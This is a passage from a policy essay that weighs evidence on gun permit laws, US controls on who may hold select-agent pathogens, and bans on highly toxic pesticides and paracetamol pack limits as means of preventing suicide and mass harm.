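| Connecticut adopts permits, 1995 | Gun homicide | 40% fall | 27.8% fall |
| | Gun suicide | 15% fall | 23.2% to 40.5% fall |
| Missouri repeals permits, 2007 | Gun homicide | 23% rise | 47.3% rise |
| | Gun suicide | 16% rise | 23.5% rise |

The estimates all have the same direction, but their size varies a lot. The longer study period also includes other laws, such as a 1999 Connecticut law that let police seize guns from people who seemed dangerous to themselves or others. That law may explain part of the larger fall in suicides.

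The 47.3 percent figure for Missouri is probably too high. McCourt and colleagues also found that homicides without guns rose by 18.1 percent, and it is hard to see why repealing a gun permit law would cause more stabbings. Something else was probably making Missouri more violent. If it raised gun homicides by the same proportion, the increase that could be due to the repeal is about 25 percent (1.473 ÷ 1.181 ≈ 1.25).

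Hasegawa, Webster and Small found a similar effect with another method in *Bracketing in the Comparative Interrupted Time-Series Design to Address Concerns about History* (2019). A recession or a drug epidemic may affect violent states more than peaceful ones, which would distort a simple comparison. They therefore compared Missouri with two groups of states, one with lower gun homicide rates before the repeal and one with higher rates. If outside events affected Missouri to an intermediate degree, the true effect should lie between the two results, which were increases in gun homicide of 17 and 27 percent.

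VerBruggen also objected that a fall in gun homicides achieves nothing if killers switch to other weapons. In *Universal Background Checks, Permit Requirements, and Firearm Homicide Rates*, which covers 1976 to 2022, Michael Siegel of Tufts University found that states with permit laws had 18.3 percent fewer gun homicides and 15.4 percent fewer homicides overall than his model predicted without such laws. This suggests that most would-be killers did not switch to another weapon.

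Neither Siegel nor McCourt and colleagues found a reduction from laws that required background checks without permits. One possible reason is weak enforcement. According to Degli Esposti and colleagues, opponents of Washington state's background-check law held an "I will not comply" rally, and many county law enforcement officials in Colorado said they would not enforce their state's law. A permit requirement may be harder to ignore because the buyer has to deal with an official before getting the gun.

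However, permits haven't had a measurable effect everywhere. The hospitalization study found that admissions for gun injuries fell after Maryland adopted a handgun licence and rose after Missouri repealed its law, but it found no clear change after Michigan's partial repeal.

### Australia after Port Arthur

In April 1996 a gunman killed 35 people in and around Port Arthur, Tasmania. Within two weeks Australia's federal and state governments agreed to ban most semi-automatic rifles and shotguns for ordinary owners, buy back those in circulation, and adopt common licensing rules. The government collected about 650,000 guns over the next year or so.

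Gun deaths fell, but they had already been falling. The Federalist (2025), a conservative American magazine, rightly calls simple before-and-after averages "grossly misleading". If a death rate is dropping by 5 percent a year and a new law has no effect, the average for the ten years after the law will still be 40 percent below the average for the ten years before it.

Researchers who tried to allow for the earlier trend disagree about what changed:

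- Baker and McPhedran, in *Gun Laws and Sudden Death*, used the earlier figures to forecast several kinds of death. Only gun suicide differed noticeably from the forecast.
- Another team built a synthetic Australia from 28 other countries. As Degli Esposti and colleagues report, it found a significant fall in homicide but not in suicide.
- Stuart Gilmour's team, in *The Effect of the Australian National Firearms Agreement on Suicide and Homicide* (2018), compared gun deaths with suicides and homicides by other means. They found no additional benefit for either. Medical Xpress reported that the fall in gun suicides was part of a trend that began in the late 1980s.

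Gilmour's comparison is a sensible way to remove general trends in suicide, but it cannot show why gun suicides were already falling. Most Australian states had passed their own gun laws before 1996, which may have contributed. *The Effects of the 1996 National Firearms Agreement in Australia*, a RAND essay by Ramchand and Saunders, concludes that the strongest evidence is consistent with fewer gun suicides, mass shootings and killings of women, though other causes remain possible. Because the ban, buyback and licensing rules were introduced together, none of this evidence isolates the effect of licensing.

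Australia is now tightening its laws again. In December 2025 two gunmen killed 15 people at a Hanukkah celebration on Bondi Beach in Sydney. One of them held a gun licence and had six registered guns. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised stricter rules, and proposals included regular licence reviews and a limit on how many guns a person may own.

### How RAND grades the evidence

The fifth edition of RAND's *The Science of Gun Policy*, published in January 2026, covers 18 types of law and 207 studies. The table shows some of its ratings, as summarised in Napoletano's *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals* (2026). "Supportive" is the highest rating.

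| Law | Likely effect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Safe storage where children could reach guns | Fewer gun deaths among young people | Supportive |
| Higher minimum age to buy | Fewer gun suicides among young people | Supportive |
| Concealed-carry permits for anyone who meets basic criteria | More homicides and violent crime | Supportive |
| Waiting periods | Fewer gun suicides and total homicides | Moderate |
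| Background checks by dealers | Fewer gun homicides | Moderate |
| Background checks on private sales | Fewer total homicides | Moderate |
| Permits to purchase | Fewer gun and total homicides | Limited |
| Permits to purchase | Fewer or less deadly mass shootings | Limited |

The grades measure confidence in an effect, not its size. RAND's *Effects of Concealed-Carry Laws on Violent Crime* (2020) defines "limited" evidence as at least one sound study with a significant result and no equally strong study that contradicts it. Permits get a lower grade than background checks even though the best-known permit studies report larger effects. The ratings for background checks are also hard to reconcile with the findings of McCourt and Siegel, so that dispute is unresolved.

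The effects of permit laws are hard to estimate because few states have changed them. In *Challenges and Prospects for Estimating Joint Effects of Gun Policies*, Murphy and Morral (2026) explain that states often pass several gun laws close together, which makes it hard to separate their effects. They also warn that with so little data, statistically significant effects may be overstated. The true benefit of a permit law is therefore probably smaller than the 40 percent first reported for Connecticut.

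Gun-rights groups distrust the research. In *Billionaire-funded 5th edition of RAND’s gun policy report as anti-gun as first*, Lee Williams of the Second Amendment Foundation objects that the philanthropists Laura and John Arnold pay for RAND's work. The funding is worth disclosing, but RAND gave permits its lowest positive grade, and a review written to promote them would probably have graded them higher.

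### Rights and self-defence

Opponents also object that a permit, whatever its effect on deaths, turns a constitutional right into a privilege regulated by the government, as TheGunMag puts it. People in the United States have no comparable right to buy fertilizer.

The Supreme Court has partly accepted this argument. In 2022 it struck down a New York law that required people to show a special need before carrying a handgun in public, and a requirement like Australia's "genuine reason" rule would almost certainly fail too. But the Court left room for permits with fixed criteria, as long as fees and delays are not excessive. A federal appeals court upheld Maryland's handgun licence in 2024.

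Delay can also endanger people who need protection. In June 2015, Carol Bowne of New Jersey was waiting for a handgun permit when her former boyfriend stabbed her to death. She had a restraining order against him, and the police had missed the 30-day deadline for deciding on her application. A state can reduce this danger by giving priority to applicants who face a documented threat.

Total homicide figures include deaths like Bowne's, so if total homicides fall after a permit law, as Siegel's results suggest, the law has prevented more killings than it has caused. But those figures leave out assaults and burglaries that an armed victim might have stopped, and researchers know little about how gun laws affect defensive use.

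### Machine guns and handguns

Americans legally own roughly 175,000 machine guns that private buyers can trade, out of perhaps 400 million guns in all. Machine guns have been in the strictest tier of regulation for about 90 years, and people have very rarely committed murder with a registered one. Handguns are in the tier below, and most adults can buy one after a quick background check. They account for most gun murders in which the police record the type of weapon.

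The machine-gun rules probably helped, but machine guns were easy to restrict because few civilians owned them in 1934 and someone who cannot get one can usually commit the same crime with a pistol. People have also found ways around the rules. The gunman who killed 60 people in Las Vegas in 2017 used bump stocks, attachments that let a semi-automatic rifle fire almost as fast as a machine gun. Criminals also fit pistols with illegal devices, some made on 3D printers, that convert them to automatic fire.

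The original 1934 bill would have put handguns in the strict tier as well, but Congress removed them after gun owners objected. Adding them now would be much harder because millions of people own them, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that the Constitution protects weapons in common use for lawful purposes. Governments can restrict a dangerous item more freely before it becomes common, but they have less evidence of its harm then.

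## Who may hold dangerous pathogens?

Tens of millions of Americans own guns, but at the end of 2024 only 8,902 people in the country were approved to handle select agents. These are the pathogens and toxins that the US government considers a potentially severe threat to people, animals or crops. The approved people worked at 230 registered organisations, mostly universities, state and local laboratories, and companies. These figures come from the 2024 annual report of the Federal Select Agent Program, which is run by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture. Unlike guns or fertiliser, most select agents can multiply, so someone with a small sample can grow more.

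### The laboratory and the list

The select agent list, which people often confuse with biosafety levels, exists mainly to prevent theft and misuse. It names particular organisms and toxins, and the people who handle them must undergo checks. Biosafety levels are meant to prevent accidents, so they grade a laboratory by how well its building, equipment and working practices keep organisms away from staff and the public. Level 1 is roughly a school teaching laboratory, while at level 4 staff wear sealed suits or handle organisms inside sealed cabinets.

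An organism can rank high in one system and low in the other. *Pathogen Security* (Morse 2015) reproduces a scheme that sorts organisms into four risk groups, each matched to a biosafety level. The tuberculosis bacterium is in group 3 with anthrax, but it is not a select agent. It kills more than a million people a year, but the disease develops slowly and is usually treatable, so the bacterium would make a poor weapon. The botulism bacterium is only in group 2, yet it is in the top tier of select agents because its toxin is so poisonous. The foot-and-mouth virus is also in the top tier because an outbreak could ruin farmers, though it rarely infects people. The select agent list therefore takes account of economic damage, which the IAEA's radiation scale leaves out.

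### Three vials of plague

In May 1995, a few weeks after the Oklahoma City bombing, an Ohio man named Larry Wayne Harris ordered three vials of plague bacteria from a company that supplies microbes to researchers. Harris had microbiology training and links to the white supremacist group Aryan Nations. He had faked a laboratory's letterhead with his home address on it.

Harris called the company to complain about the delay, and what he said about his plans made the staff suspicious. The company shipped the vials, but the staff told the CDC, and the police later found the vials unopened in his car's glove compartment. No law stopped a private citizen from buying plague bacteria. Harris pleaded guilty to one count of wire fraud.

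Congress responded in the antiterrorism act of 1996, which required health officials to list the agents that could pose a severe threat to the public and to keep them available for legitimate research. From April 1997, anyone sending or receiving one of the 42 listed agents had to register with the CDC. A laboratory that already had anthrax and never shipped any did not have to register.

That gap became obvious in 2001, when someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores. Twenty-two people fell ill and five died. Morse recounts that the FBI asked the CDC which laboratories held the strain in the letters, and the CDC had only an incomplete list.

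The USA PATRIOT Act, signed that October, was the first law to deal with possession of select agents, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Module 1.0*. It barred several groups of "restricted persons", such as people with serious criminal convictions, from having select agents. It also made possessing any biological agent without a peaceful purpose punishable by up to ten years in prison, much as Britain had done for explosives in 1883. Another act in June 2002 required every holder to register.

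Some laboratory safety experts had expected the new rules to affect 200 to 250 laboratories, but officials then counted 1,653 with listed agents or toxins, according to The Scientist's *Sweeping controls on select agents*. Many evidently gave them up, as just over 400 facilities were registered at the end of 2012. The number has mostly declined since then.

At first, the same rules applied to every select agent. In 2010 President Obama ordered officials to designate a top tier, Tier 1, for the agents with the greatest risk of deliberate misuse. His order, in a copy published by CustomsMobile, noted concerns that the cost and complexity of compliance could discourage research. A federal panel chose 13 agents. Tier 1 agents are a small share of the list, but 52 percent of registered organisations were approved for at least one in 2024.

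Since 1900, Germany has required scientists who work with dangerous pathogens to have certain qualifications and a state licence, and it passed no new biosecurity law after 2001. To get the licence, scientists must show that they are competent, whereas the United States screens them for anything that would disqualify them.

### From application to inspection

A university that wants to start studying plague tells the programme which agents it wants, what the work is, which rooms it will use and who will have access. Inspectors visit before the programme issues a certificate, which the university normally has to renew every three years. Approval can be slow. Of the seven new organisations the programme approved in 2024, one had applied in 2019.

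Under the U.S. Code, the university must also decide which employees have a "legitimate need" to handle the agent. The FBI then runs a security risk assessment on each of them, an electronic search for anything that would make them a restricted person. In 2024 the programme granted 4,210 approvals and refused 18 people. Seven of the 18 were in the country illegally and six had serious convictions. Four of the 18 appealed unsuccessfully.

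Once the university has the plague bacteria, it must keep an inventory. It needs approval before every transfer and can send samples only to another registered organisation. Harris's fake letterhead would fail at this step today, because the supplier would need the government to approve the shipment. The programme approved 231 transfers in 2024.

Inspectors return regularly, sometimes without warning. They made 196 inspections in 2024, and the programme did not suspend or revoke any registrations. Plague is a Tier 1 agent, so the university would also need three physical barriers around it, an intrusion alarm, and ongoing assessments of its staff's suitability.

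### What the controls cost research

*Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act* (Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2010) used publication records to look for harm to science. The study counted papers on anthrax and Ebola before and after the laws, excluded those the rules could not have affected, such as review articles, and compared the totals with research funding. The control was *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common cause of hospital infections that is not a select agent. The results in the table are from Morse, and the last column is derived from them.

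| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Rise in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (control) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

Research on the control organism also became more expensive, by a factor of about 1.5, so the laws cannot explain the whole rise. If the same general pressures affected all three organisms, removing their effect reduces the increase from 5.7 to about 3.7 times for anthrax and from 2.3 to about 1.5 times for Ebola.

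Many researchers' complaints fit these figures. In *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, Elizabeth Casman, who led the study, told Grant that laboratories were spending research money on cameras, guards and walls. Lisa Hensley, an Army virologist, said that clearance for a high-containment laboratory had taken her about a month in 1998 but now took new staff six to nine months. Some of that delay came from the Army's own rules, which go beyond the civilian ones.

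But the laws did not drive scientists away from the field overall. The number of papers rose, more institutions took part, and new researchers entered it, although many did not stay. International collaboration declined in research on anthrax but not on Ebola.

Morse objects that the study cannot separate the cost of the rules from other changes. Animal experiments in high-containment laboratories are expensive, and universities were charging more of their researchers' salaries to grants. Morse is not neutral, since he worked for the CDC and co-chaired the committee that designed the original rules, but his objection is a good one. Funding for anthrax research grew enormously after the letters, and money spent on new buildings or vaccine development produces fewer papers than money spent on basic research. Funding for *Klebsiella* research, the control, had no comparable surge, so the comparison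 cannot correct for this. The rules probably did make research slower and more expensive, but by less than the reported fivefold figure.

Most of the people who bear these burdens seem to accept them. In a survey Morse cites, 93.4 percent of investigators said the government should regulate select agents, and they rated the security risk assessment the most effective part of the system.

### The insider

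The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at the Army's infectious disease institute in Maryland, had sent the 2001 letters. He killed himself in July 2008 as prosecutors prepared charges, so the case never went to trial. A National Research Council panel found in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from.

If the FBI was right that Bruce Ivins carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks, almost any licensing system would have approved the attacker. Ivins had worked with anthrax for years, had a legitimate need for it, and helped the FBI analyse evidence from the attacks. The security risk assessment did not exist at the time, but he kept his access for several years after it began.

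A deeper check might have worked. In 2011 another panel, which reviewed his psychiatric records with a judge's permission, concluded that his history would have disqualified him from his security clearance if officials had known about it. This is a reason Tier 1 includes continuing assessments and annual training in recognising and reporting worrying behaviour by colleagues. These measures are more intrusive than a records search, and staff who fear losing their jobs may hide a problem instead of getting treatment.

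The case also made biodefence research look dangerous. In *Biodefense Research*, five scientists and security experts responded that the accusation against Ivins should not shake public confidence in American science (Casadevall, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2008). Society needs people who can develop anthrax vaccines, but training them also creates more people who could misuse anthrax.

### Organisms that are not on the list

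Organisms mutate, and researchers change them on purpose, whereas acetone is the same chemical in every shop. A weakened strain of a listed species may therefore be fairly safe, and an unlisted species could be very dangerous if it has a new trait.

The programme excludes weakened strains individually, but an excluded strain may still be dangerous. Malcolm Casadaban, a geneticist at the University of Chicago, died in 2009 after an infection with an excluded, weakened strain of plague. The programme's claim that no laboratory worker has died from work with select agents since 2003 is correct only because his strain did not count as a select agent.

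New threats are harder to list. Officials review the list at least every two years, and a revised version took effect in January 2025, but they did not add the SARS virus until 2013, a decade after its outbreak. Some entries now cover altered organisms as well as species, such as hybrids of the SARS virus and the virus that causes COVID-19. Researchers also need approval for certain experiments, including some that would make a select agent resistant to drugs. The programme received two such requests in 2024 and approved both.

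The US government has since relied even less on lists to decide which research to fund. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a suspension of federal funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger properties. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), published on 20 July, set the permanent rules. They apply to any organism or toxin that can cause disease or other harm. Federal money may not support work that is likely to produce one of seven outcomes, such as easier spread or resistance to vaccines, if the result could seriously harm society. An independent panel must review projects that might produce such a result but are not likely to.

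Researchers must state in writing whether their project falls under these rules. The panel may audit up to a quarter of the "no" answers each year, and an institution can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years if an answer is false.

This approach can cover an organism that nobody has thought to list, but it is harder to apply than a list because experts may disagree about whether an experiment has a "non-trivial likelihood" of making a virus spread more easily. According to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), even some scientists who want tighter regulation fear that the vague wording will add to the confusion. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reported that others worry the ban will leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. Agencies have until mid-November to publish guidance, so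 it is too early to say how strictly they will interpret the policy.

The policy leaves the select agent rules in place and binds only institutions that receive federal life-science money. A privately funded company still needs approval to hold Ebola, but the policy does not stop it from altering an unlisted virus. The government says covering private research fully would require a new law.

The biosafety guidelines of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, currently cover work with recombinant or synthetic genetic material. A draft policy from August, summarised by NIH (2026), would extend them to unmodified organisms that cause human disease. The public can comment until 19 October.

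### A sample that grows

The rules exempt small amounts of some toxins, just as the American fertilizer proposal exempted cold packs. They have no such exemption for living organisms, because a tiny sample can be grown into a large one.

Stock checks are much less informative for pathogens than for radioactive sources. Laboratories reported nine losses and no thefts in 2024, and most of the losses turned out to be record-keeping errors. But someone could take a trace of a culture without removing a vial, and the inventory would still balance.

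Many of these organisms can also be found in nature. In 2024 laboratories reported 1,484 identifications of select agents in samples from patients, animals and other sources. An unregistered laboratory must destroy such a sample, transfer it to a registered organisation or register itself. Morse acknowledges that people with some microbiological training can isolate many select agents from nature, so the rules may give a false sense of security. He considers the rules more useful for smallpox, which no longer circulates.

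Pathogens, like computer files and unlike dynamite, can be copied, so a supplier that sends out one sample cannot be sure of getting every descendant back. But anyone can copy a file perfectly in seconds, while growing a pathogen takes skill and equipment, can kill the person doing it, and may fail. These difficulties give officials time and opportunities to intervene that they would not have with a file.

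Smallpox is the strongest case for restricting who may hold a pathogen, although synthetic DNA may eventually weaken that case. After doctors eradicated the disease, countries agreed to destroy their samples or send them to one of two approved laboratories, in the United States and Russia. In 2014, a government scientist clearing out a storage room near Washington found forgotten vials of smallpox from the 1950s, and some of the virus was still alive.

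## What do pesticide bans show about removing the means of harm?

Between 110,000 and 168,000 people die each year after deliberately swallowing pesticides, about one in five suicides worldwide, according to *Restrictions on Pesticides and Deliberate Self-Poisoning in Sri Lanka* (Noghrehchi, Dawson and colleagues, 2024). These deaths are especially common in poorer farming areas, where many families keep pesticides at home.

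Several Asian governments have responded by banning the most toxic pesticides and leaving the rest on sale. The bans apply to everyone, so officials do not have to assess individual buyers. This is means restriction, which makes a lethal method harder to obtain without trying to change anyone's intentions. The bans also test fairly directly whether restricting a small top tier of products can prevent deaths while ordinary users carry on much as before.

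### Why a ban can work when intentions stay the same

As with guns, making a lethal method harder to reach can save lives because many suicidal crises are short and other methods are often less lethal. Most people who survive an attempt do not later die by suicide. *Preventing suicide by restricting access to Highly Hazardous Pesticides (HHPs)* (Rubbo, Tu and colleagues, 2025) reports that less than 5 percent of people who harm themselves later die by suicide.

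Some people also never switch to another method. A simple formula combines these points:

Deaths averted = N(f₁ − s × f₂)

N is the number of attempts people would have made with the banned method, and f₁ is the share of those that would have been fatal. The variable s is the share of people who switch to another method, and f₂ is the share of attempts with that method that are fatal.

Suppose that 1,000 people would have used a method that kills 40 percent of the time, so that 400 would have died. After a ban, 90 percent of them switch to a method that kills 10 percent of the time:

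Deaths averted = 1,000 × (0.4 − 0.9 × 0.1) = 310

These numbers are invented, but they show that a ban can prevent most of the deaths even if nearly everyone switches. If all 1,000 people switched, the ban would still prevent 300 deaths.

A ban can also increase deaths if it removes a mild product and leaves a more dangerous one on sale. If the substitute killed half of the people who used it, 450 would die instead of 400.

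The formula leaves out repeat attempts and assumes the number of people in crisis stays the same. The share who switch to another method could also be much higher among people who plan an attack over many months.

### Three countries

In 1995 Sri Lanka had the highest suicide rate in the world, about 47 per 100,000 people, according to *Prospective policy analysis*. The government banned the most toxic pesticides in stages, often after a product had become common in self-harm. By 2005 the rate had fallen to 24. Three dangerous pesticides remained widely available, and officials phased out their import between 2008 and 2011.

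*Suicide prevention through means restriction* (Knipe, Chang and colleagues, 2017) used police records to study that last round of bans. *Impact of paraquat regulation on suicide in South Korea* (Cha, Chang and colleagues, 2016) examined restrictions on the weedkiller paraquat, and *Bans of WHO Class I Pesticides in Bangladesh* (Chowdhury, Dewan and colleagues, 2017) studied a ban on all the pesticides that the World Health Organization (WHO) puts in its most hazardous class. Each study compared deaths after the ban with the number projected from the trend before it.

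| | Sri Lanka | South Korea | Bangladesh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | Three pesticides, 2008–11 | Paraquat, 2011–12 | WHO's most hazardous class, 2000 |
| Pesticide suicides per 100,000 people | 8.5 in 2011, 4.2 in 2015 | 5.26 in 2011, 2.67 in 2013 | 6.3 in 1996, 2.2 in 2014 |
| Pesticide suicides compared with the earlier trend | 937 fewer in 2015 | 847 fewer in 2013 | 35,071 fewer in 2001–14 |
| 95% confidence interval | 574 to 1,389 fewer | 533 to 1,180 fewer | 25,959 to 45,666 fewer |

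After Sri Lanka's pesticide bans, some people probably switched to other methods. In 2015, there were 394 more suicides by other methods than the earlier trend predicted, according to a table by Knipe and colleagues. (Their text gives 645, which fits neither the table nor their overall result.) If switching caused the whole increase, it offset about two-fifths of the reduction in pesticide deaths. These figures count deaths, not attempts, so they don't show what share of people switched. Overall, there were 495 fewer suicides than expected.

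Unemployment fell steadily over the same period and medical care may have improved, but Knipe and colleagues argue that neither changed abruptly enough to explain such a steep drop in suicide. Alcohol consumption rose, which would normally increase suicide.

Hospital records help show how the bans worked. Noghrehchi and colleagues studied 79,780 people who went to ten Sri Lankan hospitals after poisoning themselves between 2002 and 2019. The share of pesticide patients who died fell from 10.9 percent before the phase-out to 3.9 percent afterwards. Pesticides also fell from 45.5 to 27.5 percent of self-poisonings, while medicines, which are much less likely to kill, became more common.

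The same study describes a ban that may have backfired. From 2015 Sri Lanka restricted four much less toxic pesticides for reasons unrelated to self-poisoning. The share of patients who had taken pesticides did not fall. The death rate among those patients roughly doubled compared with the trend just before the restrictions, though it stayed below its level before the first bans. Noghrehchi and colleagues suspect that people moved to more toxic products. Fewer hospitals took part in the later years, so this result is less certain than the first, but it is what the formula predicts when f₂ is higher than f₁.

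*Reflections on the trends of suicide in Sri Lanka, 1997–2022* credits the bans with most of a 70 percent fall in suicide since the mid-1990s and with preventing about 93,000 deaths. Any such estimate depends heavily on assumptions about how many people would have died without the bans, over decades in which a civil war ended and much else changed. Sri Lanka's suicide rate is still well above the world average.

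Cha and colleagues found that a drop in pesticide suicides accounted for 56 percent of the fall in all suicides in South Korea between 2011 and 2013. Changes in unemployment, drinking and divorce did not match the pattern. But suicide had been unusually common between 2009 and 2011, after the global financial crisis and several celebrity deaths, so some of the fall may have been a return to normal.

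*Long-term effectiveness of banning highly hazardous pesticides on suicide mortality* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers the country until the end of 2023. Pesticide suicides fell from an average of 244 a month before the restrictions to 81 a month afterwards. But the average for suicides by all methods barely changed, from 1,120 a month to 1,121, partly because another method had become much more common.

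Kim and colleagues give two good reasons to doubt that people simply switched to that method. It began to spread in 2008, more than three years before the restrictions, and most of the people who died from it were younger. People aged 65 and over accounted for 55 percent of pesticide suicides but only 7 percent of deaths by the other method. Kim and colleagues also found that total suicides began to decline after the restrictions, which the two averages don't show.

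Their conclusion that there was "no evidence of method substitution" is still too strong, because they looked closely at only one alternative. The size of the benefit is also uncertain. They estimate that the ban averted 10,846 pesticide suicides over 12 years, but the 95 percent interval runs from 567 extra deaths to 29,715 fewer. *Longer term impact of pesticide bans on suicide in South Korea* (2026) gives 8,353 for a shorter period, 2012 to 2019. *Trends in pesticide suicide in South Korea, 1983–2014* found that pesticide suicides had been falling since 2004 while suicides by other methods rose, which makes the ban's effect hard to estimate precisely.

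In Bangladesh, hospitals admitted people for pesticide poisoning at about the same rate before and after the ban, but the share of these patients who died fell from 15.1 to 9.5 percent. We would expect this if people attempted suicide as often as before but with less dangerous products. The rate of suicide by hanging rose by 20 percent between 1996 and 2014, a much smaller change than the fall in pesticide deaths.

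The estimate of 35,071 fewer deaths is less certain than its confidence interval suggests. It relies on only five years of police data from before the ban, and families may hide suicides because suicide is a crime in Bangladesh. The same method also yields 76,642 fewer "unnatural deaths" of all kinds, including road accidents, drownings and snake bites. A pesticide ban cannot explain most of that reduction, so something else must have changed, perhaps the way the police recorded deaths.

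### Bans and licences

Rubbo and colleagues reviewed nine studies of Asian bans published since 2017. Pesticide suicides fell in all nine, by between 28 and 92 percent. Only five of the studies covered suicide overall, and it fell in four of them. In the Indian state of Kerala, pesticide suicides had fallen by 48 percent by 2015 after two rounds of bans, but total suicides had risen by 3 percent.

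The quality of the evidence is mixed. Rubbo and colleagues judged only one of the nine studies to have a low risk of bias in every respect. The field is also small, and Michael Eddleston, of the Centre for Pesticide Suicide Prevention in Edinburgh, co-wrote the review, the Sri Lankan hospital study and all three studies in the table above. But Kim's team, which did not include him, also found a large fall in pesticide deaths.

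Some countries tried licensing before bans. *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates*, by Lim and colleagues, covered 23 studies of pesticide restrictions in 15 countries and concluded that bans worked better than licences, according to the overview *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction*. The comparison is not entirely fair, because governments mostly introduced the licences between 1960 and 1975 and the bans between 1984 and 2012. *Paraquat at 63* (2025) reports that governments first required prescriptions, signatures or trained applicators for paraquat, and often banned it when deaths did not fall.

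Licences are likely to do badly here because a farmer has a legitimate use for pesticide and would pass almost any check. The danger comes months later, when the farmer or a relative is in crisis and the pesticide is in the house.

### Smaller packs of paracetamol

A government can also limit the quantity sold in each pack. Paracetamol is a common painkiller that can fatally damage the liver in overdose, and too many people rely on it for a ban to be realistic. In September 1998 Britain limited packs to 16 tablets in ordinary shops and 32 in pharmacies. It put similar limits on aspirin so that people would not switch to that instead.

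Smaller packs of paracetamol are meant to leave fewer tablets at home during a crisis. *Self-poisoning with paracetamol in England* describes interviews with hospital patients. Most had thought about the overdose only briefly beforehand, and they had often taken tablets that were already at home.

Paracetamol deaths in England and Wales averaged 212 a year in the six years before the law and 154 a year in the six years after. *Interrupted Time-Series Analysis of Regulations to Reduce Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Poisoning* (Morgan and colleagues) compared this fall with trends in other fatal poisonings and found little evidence that the law had caused it. Buckley and Gunnell (2007) said in *Does Restricting Pack Size of Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Reduce Suicides?* that this conclusion might puzzle readers who had seen only the averages.

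Later research has been more favourable, at least for England and Wales. *Impact of different pack sizes of paracetamol* cites reports of smaller overdoses, fewer deaths and fewer liver transplants there, but no such benefit in Scotland. Paracetamol overdoses still lead to about 50,000 hospital visits a year in England. The law probably saved some lives, but the evidence is weaker than for the pesticide bans. Australia introduced its own pack limits in February 2025, which may eventually provide a better test.

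### Harvests, and the import ban of 2021

The selective pesticide bans do not seem to have reduced harvests, though farmers and officials often worry that a ban will. Rice yields in Sri Lanka rose over the period that Knipe and colleagues studied, and South Korean crop yields increased slightly. Chowdhury and colleagues compared rice production in Bangladesh with that in four other Asian countries and saw no sign that the ban had hurt it.

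National figures like these could hide losses on particular farms, and yields might have risen faster without the bans. But a serious shortage of effective pesticides would probably have been visible.

On 27 April 2021 Sri Lanka's government announced a much broader ban, on importing all synthetic pesticides and fertilizers, and it took effect nine days later. *“Ad hoc policy decisions” in the news* says the ban was meant to save foreign currency and reduce spending on fertilizer subsidies. *The politics of glyphosate regulation* recounts that President Gotabaya Rajapaksa had earlier spoken of moving the country to organic fertilizer within a decade, so farmers had reason to expect years to prepare. The government revoked the ban in November.

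Average rice yields fell about 5 percent, from 4,802 kg per hectare in 2020 to 4,571 in 2021, according to central bank figures in *Suitability of paddy cultivation in the Western province of Sri Lanka*. But farmers had harvested much of the 2021 crop before the ban began, and rice production fell by about a third in 2022. The ban was only one cause. The country was also running out of foreign currency and world fertilizer prices had soared, so fertilizer stayed scarce even after imports became legal again.

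The ban did not visibly reduce suicides either. *The Impact of the COVID-19 Pandemic and Lockdowns on Self-Poisoning and Suicide* found that the national number of suicides stayed roughly constant from 2016 to 2021. Farmers could still use pesticides already in the country, and the most lethal products had by then been illegal for a decade. Most of the additional cost came from losing fertilizer, which had little to do with suicide.

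### What made the selective bans work

A few products caused most of the deaths. Patients in the Sri Lankan hospital study had swallowed 234 different pesticides, but earlier research there had traced three-quarters of fatal pesticide poisonings to just three. Officials could identify these from hospital records and leave the others unrestricted. Taiwan's earlier restrictions left out the pesticides responsible for most deaths and had no apparent effect on pesticide suicides, according to Cha and colleagues. But after Taiwan stopped importing and producing paraquat in 2018, pesticide suicides in 2019 were 37 percent lower than expected.

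Farmers also had adequate replacements. *Do Targeted Bans of Insecticides to Prevent Deaths from Self-Poisoning* (Manuweera, Eddleston and colleagues, 2008) reports that farmers turned to less toxic insecticides when Sri Lanka banned three common ones in the 1990s. Replacements have to be less lethal as well as effective on crops, or a ban may only change which product people die from.

Governments could control supply before the products reached farms. Sri Lanka cut import quotas for the last three pesticides it banned by a third each year, and South Korea cancelled paraquat's registration before banning its sale. Chowdhury and colleagues think such controls are easier on an island like Sri Lanka than in Bangladesh, which has long land borders. Farmers gradually used up what they had, so neither Sri Lanka nor South Korea had to search farmhouses for old bottles. In South Korea, pesticide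 suicides fell over about three years rather than at once, which Kim and colleagues attribute to stocks running out.

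## Do access controls stop people who plan mass attacks?

Pesticide bans save lives partly because many suicidal crises are short, but someone planning a mass attack may have months to find another weapon.

The formula for pesticide bans still works if it counts deaths per attack:

Deaths averted = N(d₁ − s × d₂)

N is now the number of attacks that people would have carried out with the controlled weapon, and s is the share of attackers who switch to a substitute. An attack kills an average of d₁ people with the controlled weapon and d₂ with the substitute.

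Suppose access controls keep ten attackers from getting the materials for bombs that would have killed 20 people each. If all ten use knives instead and kill two people each, the controls prevent 180 of the 200 deaths. If they all find another way to make an equally powerful bomb, the controls prevent none. This calculation leaves out attackers whom the police catch while they look for a substitute.

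British MPs argued about this in June 1972, after the government restricted a fertilizer and a weedkiller that the Provisional IRA, a group fighting to end British rule in Northern Ireland, was using in bombs. Hansard (1972) records Enoch Powell calling the order "pathetic". He said that people elsewhere could buy the same substances and did not bomb anyone with them. He thought the violence would continue until the bombers lost hope of breaking the union with Britain. Another MP, John Maginnis, compared the order to pub closing times, which he said did not stop a man who wanted a drink from getting one.

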